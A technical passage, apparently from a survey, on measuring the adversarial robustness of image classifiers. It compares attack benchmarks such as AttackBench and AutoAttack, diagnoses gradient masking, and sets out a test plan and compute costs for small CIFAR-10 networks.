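The benchmark estimates the smallest perturbation at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds by running the attack at different values of ε. It doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that works, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. If PGD first defeats an image at 10 levels, a search starting at 1 level tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Five more runs then narrow the answer to within a quarter of a level.

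These reruns all count towards the cap. PGD's 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes are consistent with ten runs of 99 steps, each followed by one forward pass to check the result. An evaluator interested in a single ε could use all 1,000 steps on it, so the benchmark puts fixed-budget attacks at a disadvantage for their intended use. The disadvantage is probably slight for PGD, which gains little after its first 20 steps or so.

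### The optimality score

The optimality score uses the robustness evaluation curve ρ(ε), which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, ρ(0). A stronger attack produces a lower curve with a smaller area under it.

Cinà and colleagues compare each curve with that of an imaginary best attack, which gets the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. They write ε₀ for the budget at which this best curve reaches zero, and measure both areas from 0 to ε₀. The optimality score on one network is

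score = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of tested attack) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of best attack)

An attack that never succeeds has an area of ρ(0) · ε₀ under its curve and scores 0. An attack that matches the best perturbation on every image scores 1.

Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.95, ε₀ is 2.5, the best attack's area is 1.0 and the tested attack's area is 1.2. The product is 2.375, so the score is

(2.375 − 1.2) / (2.375 − 1.0) = 1.175 / 1.375 = 0.85

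The area under a curve equals the attack's average distance over all test images, with initial mistakes counted as zero and anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. In this case, a score of 0.85 means that the perturbations are on average 20% larger than the best known ones. For the five images above, the areas are 6.4 for A, 6.6 for B and 5.2 when the smaller of the two distances is taken for each image. With ε₀ at 12, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.79.

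The hardest image alone sets ε₀, so the score is sensitive to outliers. If one image in 10,000 needed a perturbation of 5.0 instead of 2.5, and the tested attack also succeeded on that image, the areas would hardly change, but ε₀ would double and the score would rise from 0.85 to 0.95. The score is therefore better suited to ranking attacks on one network than to comparing an attack's performance across networks.

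The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. A new attack that finds smaller perturbations lowers the score of every attack it beats, and if all the attacks miss the true minimum on some image, the score can't reflect that. For each dataset, Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by their average score over the networks, which they call global optimality.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The L-infinity results include the three leading attacks, some familiar baselines, and PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its penalty weight during the run instead of searching for it. Targeted Auto-PGD targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

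| Attack | Code | Optimality | Success at any ε | Forward passes | Backward passes | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | Original | 97.6% | 100% | 629 | 584 | 626.1 s |
| Auto-PGD | Original | 97.5% | 100% | 775 | 755 | 711.5 s |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6% | 99.9% | 999 | 989 | 692.3 s |
| PGD | AdvLib | 93.2% | 100% | 1,000 | 990 | 281.8 s |
| PDPGD | AdvLib | 90.8% | 99.8% | 992 | 992 | 284.6 s |
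| FGSM | TorchAttacks | 62.9% | 97.6% | 40 | 20 | 7.9 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | ART | 62.5% | 86.2% | 1,321 | 640 | 2,314.4 s |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 46.8% | 98.3% | 129 | 128 | 64.1 s |

FGSM's success rate of 97.6% is a poor measure of its strength, because the benchmark counts an error at any ε. With no limit on ε, FGSM can push every pixel value to 0 or 255, which destroys the image, so the network can classify it correctly only by chance. The rate also includes images that the network already misclassified. Cinà and colleagues use this figure to detect attacks that aren't working properly, since an unlimited attack should nearly always succeed. The optimality score shows that FGSM's perturbations are much larger than necessary.

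FGSM ranks above DeepFool because the ranking averages scores over five networks. DeepFool scores 67.0% on the undefended WideResNet, against 56.2% for FGSM, but only 0.9% on the network with obfuscated gradients, where FGSM still scores 51.8%. FAB's score drops even more on that network. AdvLib's version scores at least 96.6% on the other four networks but 0.6% on this one, which keeps its average out of the top five. The overall ranking is therefore a poor reason to dismiss FAB for testing an ordinary undefended classifier.

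The runtimes are probably for one batch of 128 images on the slowest network. WideResNet-28-10 needs about 5 billion multiply-accumulates for a forward pass on one image, so 1,990 passes on all 10,000 test images would take a V100 graphics processor more than three hours, even at peak speed. Carlini-Wagner in ART made slightly fewer passes than PGD in AdvLib but took eight times as long, so most of its runtime must have come from work outside the network.

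The leading L2 attacks perform almost equally well. PDGD is closely related to PDPGD. A dash means that the attack was not in the top five on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Runtime | ImageNet optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 998 | 998 | 278.0 s | 98.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 92.9% | 775 | 755 | 709.2 s | 95.9% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 92.2% | 522 | 482 | 641.8 s | 98.1% |
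| PDGD | 91.7% | 994 | 994 | 279.6 s | – |
| FMN | 90.8% | 998 | 998 | 275.3 s | 97.1% |

A two-point difference between averages over five networks is too small to decide between these attacks. However, DDN needs no search over ε, and it also led on ImageNet. Carlini-Wagner does far better in L2 than in L-infinity. AdvLib's version of Carlini-Wagner scores 96.0% on the undefended WideResNet, against 98.0% for DDN.

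The highest-scoring attack is seldom the fastest. In L1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but Auto-PGD took three times as long. In L0, VFGA stops early and made only about 400 passes on CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 94.4% of images there and 63.6% on ImageNet. The L0 leader, σ-zero, was slower but succeeded on every image in both datasets.

### The same attack in different libraries

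Auto-PGD in L1 scored 90.9% with its original code and 25.6% in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starts, five in ART and one in the original. Under the cap, the extra starts use up the passes before the search can try smaller values of ε. ART's version still fools the network on 98.8% of images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. If an evaluator tested one ε without a cap, the restarts would only add running time, so part of this gap comes from the benchmark's rules.

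The restarts may not explain the whole gap. The 90.9% comes from a version of Auto-PGD that Croce and Hein designed specifically for L1, while the ART entry is plain Auto-PGD. In L-infinity, which has no special version, the original scored 97.5% and ART scored 77.5%, a gap of 20 points.

The original code doesn't always score highest. On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 95.9% in L2 and 97.0% in L-infinity, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss. The different loss alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points, because the original reached 97.5% in L-infinity on CIFAR-10 with its own defaults.

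BIM varies just as much. Foolbox's version scored 97.3% in L2 on ImageNet, the third-best result, while ART's version scored 22.6% in L2 on CIFAR-10, the lowest score of any L2 implementation. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the datasets differ, but they show that an attack's name doesn't reliably indicate its strength.

Some implementations crash in certain cases. The original Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the clean one, crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start. DeepFool in TorchAttacks can fail with an indexing error, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can crash during projection. An attack that runs normally but returns poor results is more dangerous than a visible crash, because it makes the classifier look robust. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues therefore warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators*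 against using library attacks without checking them, especially where regulation requires evidence of robustness.

AdvLib is also the only library whose fixed-budget attacks accept a separate ε for each image. The benchmark's search soon needs different values for different images, so the other libraries must then process the images in smaller groups. This probably explains most of the runtime gap between PGD in AdvLib and BIM in Foolbox.

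### What the best attacks share

Nearly all of the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use only its sign, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. This lets them keep moving where the gradient is small, as long as it isn't zero. The top attack in each norm also changes its step size during the run, starting with long steps to explore and finishing with short ones. Few of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum, although Auto-PGD uses momentum.

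Cinà and colleagues observed these traits in the ranking but did not test their effects by adding or removing one at a time. The changing step size may matter less than it appears to from the ranking, because PGD and BIM, which normally use a fixed step, came within 3.0 to 4.4 points of targeted Auto-PGD in L-infinity.

### Combining attacks

No attack averaged 100% in any norm, so each one missed smaller perturbations that another attack found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore divided a fixed number of passes among several attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a later benchmark by a partly overlapping team. They point out that AttackBench is limited because it judges each attack alone and gives every attack the same allowance, even if some stop improving after 100 or 200 passes.

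They started with an empty team. At each stage, they gave one attack at least 100 more passes, choosing the attack and number of passes that raised average optimality most per extra pass. They built teams with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, using 17 defended networks to choose the attacks and another 13 to test them. Average scores on the two groups of networks differed by less than 0.4 points.

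A good team doesn't necessarily include the best individual attack. DDN, which led AttackBench in L2, was available for the L2 team but received no passes at any size, presumably because the other attacks already covered the images it did well on. The L2 teams consisted of PDGD, the penalty-based attack ALMA and a new version of Auto-PGD. This version adjusts ε for each image as it runs, much as FMN does, so it needs no outer search over ε.

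Scionis and colleagues compared their teams with AutoAttack, the ensemble behind the RobustBench ranking of defended models. The table gives the number of test networks, out of 13, on which a team matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality.

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 |

The L2 result is the strongest because the smallest team did so well with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 at a single ε. The largest gain in L2 was 4.75 points. In L-infinity, no test network showed a gain of more than one point, even with 12,000 passes.

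The comparison may also be slightly unfair to AutoAttack. It tests one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten values and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, they add area and lower AutoAttack's score. This could matter when scores differ by only a few tenths of a point.

Cinà, Rony and Pintor run a public leaderboard for AttackBench, designed so that researchers can add new attacks without rerunning the old ones. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, describes the newer code package, which adds the SuperDeepFool attack but does not come with a new ranking.

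### What carries over to small classifiers

AttackBench's cap of 2,000 passes puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage, because Cinà and colleagues had to fit the attack's entire search over the penalty weight within it. The low L-infinity score is therefore for a shortened attack, in a norm where it never had much advantage. Other attacks kept their default settings, which may suit some networks better than others. The ranking reflects performance without tuning, and careful tuning could change the order of attacks that are only a point or two apart.

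Applying the ranking to phones and microcontrollers is an inference, because the undefended CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-28-10, has about 36 million parameters, more than 400 times as many as ResNet-8, and none of the networks was quantised. One of the nine, the network with the certified defence, seems fairly small, since PGD in AdvLib took 2.8 seconds on it and 260.9 seconds on the undefended WideResNet for practically the same number of passes. Auto-PGD and its targeted version also led in L-infinity on that network, with 97.8% and 97.6%, and DDN led in L2. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the certified defence had reduced clean accuracy to 39%, and ordinary small classifiers might behave differently.

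Targeted Auto-PGD in L-infinity and DDN in L2 are thus reasonable first choices for a small image classifier with several classes. Targeting adds nothing for the two-class person detector in MLPerf Tiny, because it has only one wrong class.

Choosing the single best attack matters less on a small network, because an evaluator can run several attacks on it with less computation than one attack on a large network requires. Even 12,000 passes against ResNet-8 take only about 150 billion multiply-accumulates per image, roughly a seventieth of the arithmetic in a 2,000-pass attack on WideResNet-28-10.

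## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

One forward pass on the altered image can confirm that an attack succeeded, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because it may have missed an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and sometimes a very loose one. For example, one defended CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but the same algorithm with a targeted DLR loss reduced its accuracy to zero.

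Gradient masking is the usual reason for such a gap: the model's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist nearby.

### How gradients become useless

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They describe three causes of this masking.

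A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. For example, rounding pixels to coarse levels turns a smooth slope into a staircase, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

A stochastic gradient comes from a defence that changes at random each time it runs. The gradient from one run may not help an attack on the next.

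Gradients vanish or explode when the defence runs a long loop, such as cleaning the image repeatedly with a generative model before classifying it, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages. For example, 0.9 to the power of 100 is about 0.00003, and 1.1 to the power of 100 is almost 14,000.

A gradient-based attack can fail even when the model has no extra component that hides the gradient. Large logits are enough to saturate the softmax and round the cross-entropy gradient to zero, which made defensive distillation look robust.

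Masking is often accidental. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work that found masking at certain batch sizes and learning rates even in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training.

### Symptoms

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one
- an attack without access to the gradients beats a white-box attack
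- an attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images
- random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate

Any failure by an attack with no perturbation limit is suspicious, because the attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of something else. A success rate that doesn't rise with the perturbation budget is a warning sign only for iterative attacks, since FGSM can overshoot and do worse at a larger budget on an ordinary network.

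Thermometer encoding, one of the seven masked defences, showed the second symptom. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). But adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used those examples too, so the white-box attack must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues built a stronger attack that reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

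*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) ran these checks on a ResNet-18, varying the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 and the budget from 2/255 to 64/255. Accuracy fell as either increased, which makes severe masking unlikely but doesn't rule out milder cases. Athalye and colleagues also warn that their list may not cover every form of masking.

### Repairing the gradient

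The margin and DLR losses deal with a saturated softmax, but a non-differentiable step needs a different repair. Suppose a defence first applies a function g to the image and then classifies the result with a network f. If g rounds or compresses the image, its output closely resembles its input. The attacker can run the forward pass through the real defence and, on the backward pass, pretend that g changed nothing:

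∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This is the straight-through estimator, which Athalye and colleagues generalised as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). On the backward pass, BPDA can replace the troublesome layer with any smooth function that resembles it.

Suppose a model rounds its two inputs to the nearest 0.1 and then computes the margin 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.7. The input (0.52, 0.31) rounds to (0.5, 0.3), which gives a margin of 1.0. Moving either input by 0.01 leaves the margin unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to step. The straight-through gradient, which ignores the rounding, is (3, −4). With a budget of 0.15, one sign step against this gradient reaches (0.37, 0.46), which rounds to (0.4, 0.5) and gives a margin of −0.1.

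The stand-in should replace the layer only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another, presumably because it was attacking a different model. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps.

Against a defence that uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs before each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Averaging ten independent gradients cuts the noise to about a third but takes ten times as many passes through the network. One defence published at ICLR randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. In its inventors' own tests, the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had initially classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over more of the random choices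 as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran one with EOT and reduced accuracy to zero.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" suggests a change of variables to bypass loops in a defense that make gradients vanish or explode, though backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) can also work. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack on CIFAR-10, and BPDA reduced it to 9%.

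Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that masked their gradients and partly defeated the seventh. The two defences that showed no masking both used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works. For example, if the defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, the attack has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image.

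Researchers proposing a defence now usually test it with adaptive attacks themselves, but they often miss its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

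### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein had a more limited aim. They wanted a fixed test that needs no tuning, which would at least catch the common failures, and proposed it as the minimum for any new defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
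3. A targeted version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack, also for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, for 5,000 forward passes.

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. The targeted DLR loss also uses the fourth-highest logit, so it needs at least four classes, while the untargeted version needs three.

Square Attack uses only the network's scores, not its gradients, so it still works where gradients are zero or misleading. It picks a square region of the image at random, changes the pixels inside it within the budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start at about 80% of the image and shrink as the attack proceeds.

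The next table shows the robust accuracy of five networks from Croce and Hein's tests under each attack. The L-infinity budgets are about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
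| Modified training loss, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.40% |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.50% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.40% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

Croce and Hein tested four attacks on 49 deterministic networks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, FAB and Square Attack each failed badly on at least one network. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most reliable, never more than 12 points worse than the best attack on any network. The four attacks combined gave a lower robust accuracy than the originally published figure for 48 of the networks, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points.

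The k-winners-take-all defence shows why the ensemble includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output jumps. FAB never succeeded against this network, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The full ensemble reduced it to 18.50%, but even that figure greatly overestimated the network's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack ten restarts and 10,000 passes per run, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

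### What AutoAttack costs

Testing an image that survives all four attacks takes about 9,730 passes, or 122 billion multiply-accumulates on ResNet-8. This total counts two passes per step for Auto-PGD, three per step for FAB, and a few extra at the end of each FAB run.

Few evaluations need that many passes on average, because AutoAttack discards the images the network already gets wrong and runs each later attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Melis, Scionis and colleagues counted the passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Less Is More?* (2025). The averages below are for an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is one minus their success rate, which evidently includes images the network misclassified before the attack.

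| Attack | Passes for an image that survives | Average passes over all images | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 200 | 186 | 61.2% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1,800 | 1,074 | 58.6% |
| Targeted FAB | 2,730 | 1,599 | 58.6% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 2,933 | 58.6% |
| Total | 9,730 | 5,792 | |

Dropping images therefore saved about 40% of the passes. It saves far more on an undefended network, because the first attack usually succeeds on nearly every image and the average stays close to 200.

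FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the passes on this network and defeated no further images. The results were almost the same on two other adversarially trained networks. But on a k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks unless there is reason to suspect masking. Since Square Attack is one of the better ways to detect masking, it seems safer to run it on a sample of the images that Auto-PGD did not defeat than to drop it.

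### Indicators of attack failure

An evaluator can also look for faults in the record of the attack's run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, each with an indicator that can be checked automatically and a fix.

| Failure | Automatic sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
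| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| Faulty code | The last image fails, but an earlier one in the same run succeeded | Return the best image found |
| Too few steps | The best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
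| Attack gets stuck | An attack with no budget limit fails | Change the loss |

The first two checks and the last need only about ten images. The other three use the record of an attack that the evaluator has to run anyway. The faulty-code problem affected PGD in the popular libraries Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks.

Pintor and colleagues then re-evaluated seven published defences, fixing the attack failures that the indicators detected. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 test images, so each percentage point represents one image.

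| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
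| Extra class for rejected images | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The ensemble of networks had seemed robust only because its original evaluation ran PGD for ten steps. A hundred steps reduced its accuracy from 48% to zero. The fix for k-winners-take-all was much more laborious because it required averaging over 2,000 random points. The DLR loss worked against distillation but failed against the detector and often against the rejection class, where all the logits became nearly equal far from the training data, so the loss's denominator shrank almost to zero. Both Auto-PGD attacks had to use transfer against JPEG compression because they couldn't differentiate through it.

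In control tests, PGD triggered no indicators on either an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. Auto-PGD gave less reassuring results on six other robust networks. Even with no budget limit, it failed on at least two of ten images for every network, and on all ten for one of them.

Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they didn't produce a stronger attack on these networks, so the true robust accuracy at 8/255 may be no lower than the published figure. The unlimited test itself may also be at fault. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, which becomes enormous when the budget has no limit. In AttackBench, where the search tried a series of finite budgets, Auto-PGD eventually succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

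### RobustBench, and what a leaderboard can settle

Croce, Hein and others set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of defended image classifiers, to compare defences under the same attack. It tests submissions with AutoAttack and restricts the kinds of model it admits, to keep out defences that merely disable gradients. Its maintainers also accept stronger attacks and adaptive evaluations, so the table lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. If Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks, RobustBench flags the evaluation as potentially unreliable. The flag is a useful warning but doesn't prove that the defence is broken, because Square Attack also did best on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, whose robust accuracy fell by only about a point.

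AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard test in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The leaderboard offers little evidence about microcontroller networks. *Initial Query* reproduces its CIFAR-10 L-infinity table from about 2024, in which the leading model had 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy. The second-ranked model, a WideResNet-70-16, has about 267 million parameters, some 3,400 times as many as ResNet-8.

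Small networks were also rare in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests. The smallest CIFAR-10 network was probably a ResNet-20, which normally has about 270,000 parameters. Its clean accuracy was 78.91%, below the 85% that MLPerf Tiny requires, and its robust accuracy was 34.95%. A ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, reached 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy.

Critics disagree about whether AutoAttack is too strong or too weak. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD instead, because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. It also cites complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Near-zero scores are useless for ranking undefended networks, but a weaker attack may rank them by how well they mask their gradients. Using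 a smaller perturbation budget or comparing minimum-norm distances avoids that problem.

The more serious criticism of AutoAttack is that it is a fixed test and can't adapt to a new defence. *Auto-ART* describes the same weakness in tests of diffusion-based purification, which cleans images with a generative model. Evaluators had used flawed gradients and a single random cleaning per image, and both made the defence look stronger than it was. AutoAttack's results are therefore most convincing for ordinary deterministic networks with no unusual components. Most small classifiers fit this description before quantisation.

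### A test plan for one small CIFAR-10 model

Suppose someone has adversarially trained a ResNet-8 and wants to know its robust accuracy at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. The plan below starts with checks that need little compute and ends with a full ensemble of attacks. The pass counts include a final forward pass to check each result.

| Stage | Images | Passes per image | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
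| Clean accuracy | 10,000 | 1 | The upper limit for every later result |
| Gradient and noise checks | 10 | 102 | Non-zero gradients and a steady loss nearby |
| FGSM | 1,000 | 3 | A first upper bound |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1,000 | 41 | Lower accuracy than under FGSM |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1,000 | 201 | Nearly the same accuracy as with 20 steps |
| PGD, 100 steps, no budget limit | 100 | 201 | Accuracy of zero |
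| AutoAttack | 10,000 | Up to 9,730 | Little or no gain from Square Attack |
| PGD with the margin loss, 10 restarts | 1,000 survivors | Up to 2,010 | Few or no further errors |

If a gradient is zero or the loss is erratic, the evaluator should repair the attack before running PGD, because the results would otherwise be unreliable. If FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, the likely causes are a bad step size, faulty code or gradient masking. A large drop in accuracy between 20 and 100 steps means that the attack hasn't converged and needs more steps. If PGD with no perturbation limit leaves some images correctly classified, the evaluator should first change the step size and the loss.

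The evaluator can stop early if PGD reduces accuracy to nearly zero. Those errors are real even if the gradients are unreliable, provided that the altered images stay within the budget and are still misclassified after rounding to whole pixel levels. An undefended ResNet-8 will probably fail at this point, and AutoAttack would find almost no further errors.

Suppose the adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 80%, and its robust accuracy is 45% after the first part of AutoAttack, 42% after the second, and unchanged after that. AutoAttack then needs an average of roughly 4,200 passes per image, or 42 million for the whole test set. All the earlier stages together take about 276,000 passes, less than 1% of that. On ResNet-8, the 42 million passes need about 530 trillion multiply-accumulates. On WideResNet-28-10, the same amount of computation would be enough to run AutoAttack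 on only about 11 images that survive every part, so there is little reason to skip the full test on a small model.

The number of test images limits how precise the result is. For a measured rate of 42%, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with 10,000. A one-point difference between two models tested on 1,000 images each is weak evidence that either is more robust.

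If Square Attack defeats many images that the gradient-based attacks missed, the 42% figure isn't trustworthy, and the evaluator needs to find the cause and design an attack that accounts for it. The same applies if the model has a random layer, a detector or a preprocessing step, regardless of the AutoAttack result. The margin-loss stage is a last check for an ordinary network and doesn't replace that work.

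If every check passes, the evaluator can report that the network misclassified 58% of test images under these attacks at 8/255, including the 20% it got wrong without any attack. No attack tried so far has caused an error on the other 42%. The result applies to the full-precision network, and an int-8 version needs its own test because its rounding can also mask gradients.

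## How model size and architecture affect attack results

Attacking a small network takes less computation than attacking a large one, because each pass involves less arithmetic. Whether the small network is easier to fool within a given perturbation budget is a separate question, as is whether adversarial training could make it as robust as the large one. Published comparisons often treat these three questions as one, and they tend to change the architecture, training method or image size along with the number of parameters.

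### Arithmetic and running time

Comparisons of model size often use MobileNetV2 as the small network and ResNet-50 as the large one. *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) reports 300 million multiply-accumulates for one 224×224 image. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports 3.8 billion for ResNet-50. Twenty steps of PGD, each with one forward and one backward pass, take about 40 times as many operations.

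| | ResNet-8 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32×32 | 224×224 | 224×224 |
| Parameters | 0.08 million | 3.5 million | 25.6 million |
| Multiply-accumulates, one forward pass | 12.6 million | 300 million | 3.8 billion |
| Multiply-accumulates, 20-step PGD | 0.5 billion | 12 billion | 152 billion |

Attacking ResNet-50 takes nearly 13 times as much computation as attacking MobileNetV2, although ResNet-50 has only about seven times as many parameters. The computation needed for 20 steps on ResNet-50 is enough for about 250 steps on MobileNetV2, or for twelve 20-step attacks from random starting points.

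Running time usually differs by less than the amount of arithmetic does. A graphics processor takes a short time to start each layer, however little arithmetic the layer contains, and MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 each have about 50 layers. Suppose the processor performs 5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second and needs 10 microseconds to start a layer. For a single image, a forward pass then takes 560 microseconds on MobileNetV2 and 1,260 on ResNet-50, a ratio of 2.25. With 128 images in a batch, the starting time hardly matters and the ratio rises to 12.

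Even that assumes both networks use the processor equally efficiently, which is unlikely. MobileNetV2's depthwise convolutions perform only nine multiplications for each value they read, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

Image preparation can also take longer than the attack. *Integrated Robust Optimization for Lightweight Transformer Models in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) describes adversarial training of MobileViT, a network small enough to run on phones that combines convolutions with transformer attention layers. MobileViT takes 256×256 images, so the 32×32 CIFAR-10 images had to be enlarged first. Moving this resizing to the graphics processor cut one epoch of training with ten-step PGD from 90 minutes to 45. Preparing images had therefore taken at least half the original time, and using a smaller network would not have reduced that part.

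Some studies measure how long an attack takes to succeed, which depends on both the duration of each pass and the number of passes needed. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.91 seconds on Inception V3 (27 million parameters) and 3.50 seconds on Inception-ResNet V2 (56 million). The larger network was also harder to fool, so part of the extra time may have come from extra passes. Attack time followed no clear pattern among the three MobileNets tested.

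### Undefended networks at common budgets

A competent iterative attack fools nearly every undefended network on nearly every image at the perturbation budgets most papers use. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) trained five networks to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones and attacked them with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The table gives each network's accuracy on all 660 test images after ordinary training, and the last column shows accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss.

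| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15% | 55.91% | 0.30% | 0.00% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03% | 56.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.55% | 47.88% | 0.45% | 0.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.94% | 65.00% | 0.91% | 0.00% |
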